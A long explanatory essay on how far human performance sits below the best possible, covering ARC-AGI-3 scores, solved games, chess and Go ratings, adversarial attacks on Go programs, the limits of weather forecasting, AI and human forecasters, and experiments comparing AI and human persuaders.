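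Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily overstate progress. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already tested Sol with similar memory features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result as 38.3%. That is almost five times 7.8%, whereas OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

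Whether such features are fair depends on what they contain. Chollet rejects any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings available to every customer. An earlier experiment with Duke University supports this distinction. Using a harness handwritten for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In terms of Chollet's formula, the harness supplied prior knowledge that was not accounted for in the score, whereas a general memory feature supplies no knowledge of the games.

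ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a comparison with people may be fairer with the adapter. In another setup, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it built a navigation tool, then added tools for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no such help.

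### How to read a near-perfect score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model's score of 99.9% as a sign that it has saturated ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI. The games are small and closed, the same action always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards. However, it had wrongly predicted that AI systems would still need more actions than people even when they solved a game, and Astra needed fewer.

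Chollet has long read his tests in this asymmetrical way. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he says that a system that fails ARC-AGI-1 is almost completely unable to deal with unfamiliar problems, while one that passes has only been shown to have some fluid intelligence. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said in the spring of 2026 that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard, there has been real progress. But if AGI means being able to acquire any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do, no single test can establish it. Researchers can only keep looking for tasks that people still learn faster, and become more confident that a system has reached AGI as they fail to find any.

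The scores also don't show how efficiently the models learn in Chollet's sense. ARC-AGI-3 counts what a model does in the game but not what it learned before, and only developers know how much game-like material their models trained on. In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett raises the general problem that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A hospital rewarded for short stays, for example, may send patients home too early.

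Some evidence of this comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot establish what Anthropic used. If he is right, some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was skill acquired from training data, which the 2019 definition is meant to discount.

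The number of actions is more informative than the percentage about whether intelligence has an upper bound. Astra's score of 99.9% is very near the maximum, and because of this ceiling effect it doesn't show how far above people Astra is. ARC Prize therefore also compared Astra's actions on each level with the median among people who finished it, from tests of about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

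This counts against the claim that the human ball is nearly round. If Astra finishes a level in 48 actions and the median player needs 100, the median player's efficiency is at most 48% of the best possible on that level. The gap would be smaller against better players, such as the baseline The Decoder described at the test's launch, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. People may also try things out because they lose nothing by making an extra move, while a model can think for as long as its budget allows before it acts.

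Chollet could also reply that the count starts too late. Before the first level, an adult already has a few decades of experience, and Astra has trained on far more text than anyone could read. If all that experience belongs in the denominator, people may still have the better ratio. They certainly need less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

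Astra's results also don't show how close it is to the best possible performance. A player who already knew the rules could finish each level in some minimum number of moves, but a first-time player needs extra moves to learn them. The number of moves an ideal first-time player would need depends on which games she should expect, just as the guessing game took ten examples because there were 1,024 possible rules.

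## Games and the distance to perfect play

For most tasks, nobody knows the best possible performance. Games are an exception, because their rules fix every legal move. In principle, a computer can work out the best result each player can force, and computers have done this for a few games. We can then ask how far the best human players were from perfect play.

### What it means to solve a game

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces one or two stones wins at once. A player who faces three loses, because either move leaves one or two for the opponent. With four or five stones, the player to move can win by leaving three. Working backwards like this shows that the player to move loses to a perfect opponent only when the number of stones is a multiple of three.

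The same reasoning applies to any finite game without chance or hidden information. If neither side makes a mistake, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution.

| Level | What is known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play, but not how to achieve it | Hex on large boards (the first player wins) |
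| Weak | The result and a way to achieve it from the starting position | Go-Moku (the first player wins) |
| Strong | The result from every position that can arise | Awari |

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer and his colleagues started working on it in 1989 and announced in 2007 that they had weakly solved it, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

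They worked from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, their computers found the result of every position with one piece, then with two, and so on up to ten pieces, about 39 trillion positions in all. Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions whose results were already in this database.

The forward search could skip most of the game's positions. To prove that a player can avoid losing, a program has to consider all the opponent's moves but needs only one good answer to each. If both sides always had eight moves to choose from, ten turns would allow about a billion sequences, but a proof might need only about 33,000. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million. Faster computers also helped. The eight-piece database took seven years to compute the first time, but only a month in 2001.

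The best human checkers player, Marion Tinsley, had come very close to perfect results, losing only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992, he narrowly won a title match against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team built. According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*, he drew the first six games of a 1994 rematch before illness forced him to withdraw.

Tinsley's record may make him look slightly closer to perfection than he was, because a losing mistake doesn't affect the record if the opponent doesn't exploit it. But his opponents included the best players of four decades, and a perfect player could have improved on his record only by avoiding three losses and winning more of the drawn games. Human experts had also suspected for decades that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw.

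### Chess and its ratings

Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, so nobody expects to solve it soon. Computers have solved only its endings, using endgame tablebases that list the perfect result for every position with up to seven pieces. Some of the wins in these tables take more than 500 moves, and *Truth From Zero?* (2017) notes that neither people nor engines without the tables would find many of those moves. A player can therefore be strong in ordinary games and still make large errors in unusual positions.

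For the rest of chess, we have to compare players with one another. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference *D* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
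| 800 | 99% |

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, has 2804 points, and the next two players have 2792 each, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). The engine Stockfish 18 has 3804 points, according to Rebel's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*. If both numbers were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect about one draw in 160 games and no wins.

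Human and engine ratings are not quite on the same scale, however. Ratings are comparable only among players who compete with one another, directly or through shared opponents, and *Giraffe* (2015) points out that engines have played too few rated games against people to link the two groups accurately. An engine's rating also varies between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list for chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 on another, which has different opponents and starting positions.

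### Why draws compress the scale

In Rebel's test, Stockfish 18 played 3,000 games against each of nine other engines. Draws made up 62% of all games and 70% of those against Stockfish's closest rival. Testers often start such games from openings that favour one side, because balanced openings would produce even more draws. White won five times as often as Black in this test, so its openings probably favoured one side too.

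Frequent draws make a difference in skill look small. Suppose one engine wins three games for every one it loses. The more games end in draws, the closer its score is to 50%, and the smaller its lead in rating.

| Share of draws | Score of the better engine | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.25% | 2 |

The same thing seems to be happening at the top of the rating lists. In *scct unofficial 5* (2026), Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its games and is only 3 points ahead of Stockfish 17, which is less than the margin of error. Stockfish 18 may be much better at finding wins in difficult positions, but its opponents rarely lose from the positions in the test. If chess is a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who made no losing mistakes. A perfect player's rating lead over a very good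 engine might therefore be small, even though only the perfect player would know the result of every position.

### Estimates of perfect chess

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, estimated a perfect player's rating from how often a strong engine could avoid losing to it. In *Truth From Zero?*, he assumed that a slightly randomised version of a champion engine would score at least 10 to 15% against any opponent. By the Elo formula, the opponent could then be at most about 300 to 380 points stronger. Stockfish was rated 3226 on the list he used, so he put perfect play at no more than 3500 or 3600.

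The randomness matters because an opponent who knew exactly how an engine would respond could repeat the same winning game forever.

Regan later made a stronger assumption in *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes for a University at Buffalo seminar. He considers it plausible that today's best engines would score at least 25% against any opponent. If so, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, which he takes to mean no higher than the 3800s. He treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable rating range for perfect play.

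The estimate depends on the assumed score, and no engine has played a perfect opponent. Peter Gerdes, a reader of the 2017 article, objected that such an opponent could keep steering the engine into positions where it was likely to make mistakes. Regan replied that a program that scored more than 90% against the engine would refute his assumption. The assumption is therefore testable, but failing to find such a program would not prove it.

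A second method, used in Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, compares players' moves with the choices of a strong engine. Players with higher ratings make smaller errors, so a researcher can extend a line through the data to the rating at which the average error would be zero. One such line gives 3571. But the result depends heavily on the games and the type of curve. In Regan's seminar notes, one set of games gave 3193 and another gave more than 4600. The engine that judged the moves played at only about 3100 to 3200, so it couldn't reliably detect errors by much stronger players.

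Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling on chess engines' Elo ratings near 4000. He argues that a sufficiently strong engine can always hold a draw, so no opponent can be rated far above it. This is a reason to expect a ceiling, but he doesn't calculate how high it would be, and much of the article consists of answers from ChatGPT.

Other estimates extend trends far beyond the data. In 2013, Diogo Ferreira had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at different search depths, and each extra half-move (a move by one player) added about 66 rating points. If that gain stayed the same from 20 half-moves to 80, the rating would reach almost 6900.

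| Assumption | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| A top engine of 2017 scores at least 10–15% against anyone | At most 3500–3600 |
| A top engine of 2025 scores at least 25% against anyone | At most the 3800s |
| Draws keep increasing with rating and thinking time, as estimated by a reader of Friedel's article | 3700–3800 |
| Draws increase with rating in a straight line to 100% | About 5200 |
| Each extra half-move of search stays worth 66 points | About 6900 |

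Some of this spread comes from the different rating lists. The question is also incomplete, because there are many perfect ways to play. In a drawn position, one perfect player might choose at random among the moves that keep the draw, including moves that are easy for the opponent to answer. Another might always choose the move that is hardest to answer. Neither would lose a drawn position, but the second would win far more games and have a higher rating.

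We are fairly confident that perfect play is hundreds of rating points above the best people, since existing engines already are. We are much less certain how far it is above the engines.

### Go

In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board wins. White usually gets a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out tied scores, so a small advantage in skill can decide a game.

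This helps explain why programs have a larger lead over people in Go than in chess. *Truth From Zero?* put the chess program AlphaZero less than 700 points ahead of the best people in 2017, but AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points ahead in Go. The comparison is rough, because the programs and the people belonged to different rating pools. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a later Go program, KataGo, was more than 600 points ahead of the top human, even with a modest amount of search.

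Handicaps give a more direct measure. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and players can increase the number until the contest is even. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, and beat him. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played the South Korean program HanDol twice with a two-stone handicap and won one of the games. These three games suggest that the fair handicap for top professionals was around two stones at the time, but they are too few to settle what it is against today's programs.

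Go professionals used to guess that they would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect player. Nobody can check this, because Go on a full board has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, far more than chess. The guess may have been right, but the professionals made it before they had seen any player much better than themselves.

### What more computing time buys

A chess engine with more time can look further ahead, but each extra half-move takes several times as much work because the number of possible continuations multiplies. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses this to explain why engines' ratings rose in a roughly straight line for decades while computers became exponentially faster.

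Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Go. KataGo's rating rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of positions it searched per move. For one version, they estimated, partly by extrapolation, that a fiftyfold increase added 834 points, or about 150 per doubling. A later version gained about 240 points per doubling when it searched far fewer positions. The gain per doubling may therefore shrink slowly as the search grows, but the two versions are not directly comparable.

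Chess engines also tend to gain less from each doubling of thinking time as thinking times get longer and draws become more common. ChessBase reports that Chinook's developers found that deeper search in checkers eventually brought diminishing returns.

Even if each doubling of computing time adds the same number of points, each extra hour adds less than the one before. If the first extra hour adds 150 points, the next 150 take two more hours and the next 150 take four. Every finite game has a ceiling, so the line must flatten eventually, but we can't predict where from a line that is still straight.

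### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

A player can have a very high rating without playing close to perfectly in every position. Wang and colleagues showed this by training a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo strong enough to beat any human.

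The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by letting it form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

This produces a circle in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No single set of ratings can describe all these results, because the Elo formula assumes that a player who beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones.

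More thinking time did not remove the weakness. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. First, it examined versions of KataGo that the developer had trained on examples of the trick. These resisted the original adversary but lost to new ones. One new adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of its games at a moderate level of search. Next, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo was trained to stop them. A fresh adversary still won 81% of the time, after using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program. Finally, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it was also vulnerable to the ring trick.

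A novice can learn to defend against the ring trick from a short explanation. Training on many examples taught the programs to handle those rings but not slightly different ones. They still play far above the human level on average because such positions hardly ever arise in normal games. A perfect player would choose correctly in every position, including rare ones like these.

### What the best player's rank reveals

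The gap between the best human play and perfect play differs greatly from game to game. It is zero in tic-tac-toe, was apparently small in checkers for Tinsley, and is large in chess and Go. Hutter used chess as an example of a game in which players can keep improving without reaching perfection, and engines have done so thus far.

Being the best player known was therefore weak evidence of being close to perfect play. Tinsley and Lee Sedol both reached the top of games that people had studied for centuries, but their records against other people would not have revealed that Tinsley had almost nothing left to gain while Lee had much further to go. Lee lost 4–1 to a version of AlphaGo in 2016, and the following year AlphaGo Zero, after three days of self-play, was rated about 760 points above that version.

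Most work is harder for a machine to learn through practice than these games are. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, see the whole board and know at the end of each game who won. A doctor cannot treat the same patient a million times, and she often has to decide without some of the relevant facts. People may also disagree about whether a treatment that prolongs life but causes pain has succeeded. A program that surpasses people at Go in a few days may therefore need much longer to surpass them at medicine, or missing information may limit how good it becomes.

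Games can make the room for improvement elsewhere look smaller than it is. Even a brilliant checkers player can do no better than draw against perfect play. But someone trying to cure a disease can invent a better microscope, run a different experiment or find a way to prevent the disease instead. The best result possible with today's tools may be far below what is possible with tools not yet invented.

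## Limits on predicting and persuading

When a task must be done with incomplete information, the best possible performance depends on how much information is available, and it may be only a little above what people already achieve. Weather forecasting is such a task, unlike chess, where a player sees the whole board and knows exactly what each move will do to it. Forecasters have only rough measurements of the air, and small errors in them can spoil a forecast within days.

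### How errors grow in a chaotic system

A system is chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every two days, and her forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times as large as at the start. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. If she buys instruments that are 1,000 times as precise, the error needs ten more doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast lasts about another 20 days.

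| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

These returns diminish steeply, but the total gain has no ceiling, because each further thousandfold improvement adds the same 20 days. There is a ceiling only if smaller errors grow faster than larger ones. If halving the error added two days the first time, one day the second, half a day the third and so on, infinitely many halvings would add only four days. Meteorologists have long thought that the atmosphere behaves like this, because small disturbances grow much faster than large ones.

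Physics also limits how small the initial error can be. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces off a disk on the table. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can launch a ball with more than atomic precision, so no intelligence could predict from the launch where the ball will be after a dozen bounces.

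### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Scientists generally put the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report, in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates are slightly higher. A 2019 study found that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Detailed simulations suggest a limit of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days in the tropics.

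Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from records of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, changed the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjusted starting conditions reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case.

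The adjustments for 61 of the starting times were based on 32 days of later weather. By a common standard, these forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and they remained measurably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the later weather. The method shows only that there are starting conditions from which GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month. Part of the improvement also comes from the new starting conditions compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers gave the same conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

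The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in weather data, so the new starting conditions are plausible. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the rapid growth of small disturbances may have little effect on large weather patterns, in which case the real limit is well beyond two weeks. But the version of GraphCast they used divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, too large to show most of those disturbances. Small errors in GraphCast also double about once a day, and 30 doublings multiply an error by a billion, so finding the right starting conditions in advance would probably require far better measurements than we have. The study makes the two-week limit less certain, but forecasters cannot yet use its method to predict further ahead.

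### What chaos implies for a superintelligence

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. The AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) argues that chaos rules out anything close to this. Even if the present fully determines the future, small errors in measuring the present can grow into large errors in predicting the future. Since every measurement has some error, some predictions are impossible even with unlimited thinking.

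Some things about a chaotic system can be predicted, and the essay does not claim otherwise. We can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but we know roughly how often it rains there in April. A superintelligence might find more such patterns. In some systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably, so past statistics are a poor guide.

The essay extends the argument to people. Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, though it is unclear how much this affects the whole brain. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

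*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that these limits are real but would not stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay gives one reason, which is that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A pilot cannot forecast each gust during a landing, but she can correct for it when it comes. Chaos therefore limits prediction much more than control, at least where someone can observe the results and react in time.

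### Separating avoidable error from uncertainty

Nobody has equations for elections, wars or prices like those for the weather, so researchers judge forecasters by their records. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

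Suppose the available information gives a candidate a probability *q* of winning, and a forecaster states the probability *p*. Her average score over many such cases is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She can reduce the first part to zero by stating the right probability, but her forecast doesn't affect the second part. If *q* is 70%, her average score depends on her forecast as follows.

| Forecast | Avoidable error | Remaining uncertainty | Average score |
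|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Better information can reduce the remaining uncertainty too. A private survey might have a three-in-four chance of raising the candidate's probability to 90% and a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 10%. The average probability is still 70%, but a forecaster who sees the survey can expect a score of 0.09 instead of 0.21. Extra cues likewise raised the limit on accuracy in the lens model. The limit for world events thus depends on what a forecaster can find out, and nobody can infer it from her score.

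### AI systems against expert forecasters

Some people forecast much better than others, and the best in forecasting tournaments are known as superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

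ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two sets of questions. The dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern unusual events. The institute converts Brier scores to a scale from 0 to 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always guessing 50% scores 50% on this scale and perfect foresight scores 100%. No forecaster could reach 100% on questions that are truly uncertain.

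In March 2026, superforecasters still led AI systems on both market and dataset questions. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and 17 entries led them in early results on dataset questions.

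A system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters without being equal to them. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It plans a new round with them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with enough entries, one will pass by luck. If each of 20 equally good systems independently had a 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the arithmetic is sound.

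The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and machines on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots did against a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
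| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to show that either team is better. Among individuals, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so combining more bots did not help. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems could overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

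Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would infect at least five people who had not been on board. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

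The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions extended only about four months ahead. The cup also rewards staying close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict contests between people and machines. It attributes the machines' success mainly to the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results published in Amharic by Ethiopia's election board.

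AI systems and the best people are therefore about equally accurate on questions about events a few months ahead. Both may be close to the limit of what anyone could know, or AI systems may be passing the human level as they continue to improve. Forecasting scores from the next few years should help to distinguish these explanations. If forecasts stop improving while the same models keep getting better at other work, the first explanation will look more likely.

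Most decisions also require conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a particular action were taken. A minister considering a new law, for example, wants to know how it would affect crime, not just what the crime rate will be. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still think AI is worse than superforecasters at answering them. AI's record on ordinary questions may therefore overstate how useful its forecasts are for making decisions.

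### Predicting individual lives

In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. The data covered 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables for each, collected from the child's birth to age nine. Using this data, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

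The researchers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning entries did little better than a simple formula with four variables. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between predictions and outcomes, compared with an average of 0.79 for the best weighted sums in the lens-model studies.

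Different methods also tended to go wrong on the same families, which suggests that the predictions were limited by the data rather than by the teams' skill. In 2024, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 40 of the families and found that some outcomes depended on events after the age of nine or on circumstances that the survey had not recorded. A better survey would remove some of the errors caused by unrecorded circumstances, and data on millions of families could reveal patterns that data on a few thousand cannot. But neither would reveal, when a child is nine, that a parent will fall ill four years later, unless there are already signs of the illness.

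### The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that relatively few real-world tasks allow AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people already perform close to the limit this sets.

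They predict that AI will not be able "to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions need refining, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience or poorly calibrated probabilities.

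The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. Calling the forecasting claim already false goes too far, because the fairest test so far, between ten professionals and ten bots, ended almost level, and the Metaculus Cup did not pit AI systems against a trained team. But the essay's prediction looks less safe than it did in 2025, when the professionals were still winning easily.

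### Persuading people in conversation

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

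The best persuaders in every human group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues for everyone.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
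| 87 laypeople who did best in a tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool showed the debaters how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The AI's lead, measured the same way before and after, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

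The best individual human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. Someone who had studied only people might have concluded that a short conversation could have an effect of at most about 10 points. Similarly, Go professionals could not have learned from one another how far they were from perfect play.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims also tended to persuade more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants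 could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

Speed was decisive in these conversations, although Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that people are slow, say that speed is irrelevant in most areas. But the AI showed no special skill at choosing words that could make up for writing less, so the results don't suggest that it has found arguments that people could not find.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

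These results don't refute the second prediction, which concerns acts against a person's own interest. Changing one's mind about a policy doesn't harm a person's interests, and people often give to charity voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus for that reason. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something that harms them, which few ethics committees would allow. But the results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

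The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fits the view that long-term control over people is difficult, though someone who talks to an AI every day might be easier to influence than someone who did so once. The experiments involved only text conversations between strangers, so a friend or a trusted doctor may still persuade better than any AI.

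### Marginal returns to intelligence

If a task requires other things besides intelligence, we can ask how much a little more intelligence would help. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics and calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, training more pilots achieves little. Amodei names five factors that can similarly limit what more intelligence achieves.

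| Limiting factor | Example | What more intelligence can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow | Run experiments in parallel, or replace some animal tests with faster ones |
| Need for data | Physicists lack results from larger particle accelerators | Design better instruments and learn more from existing data |
| Complexity | The paths of three bodies that attract one another can be chaotic | Predict slightly further ahead, or find a plan that needs no prediction |
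| Human constraints | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Improve procedures and win people over, within legal and ethical limits |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back a great deal at first and less later, because intelligence can find ways around many of them. He suggests that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speedup, far smaller than the speedup in thinking that such an AI could have over humans. He bases the figure on judgement rather than calculation.

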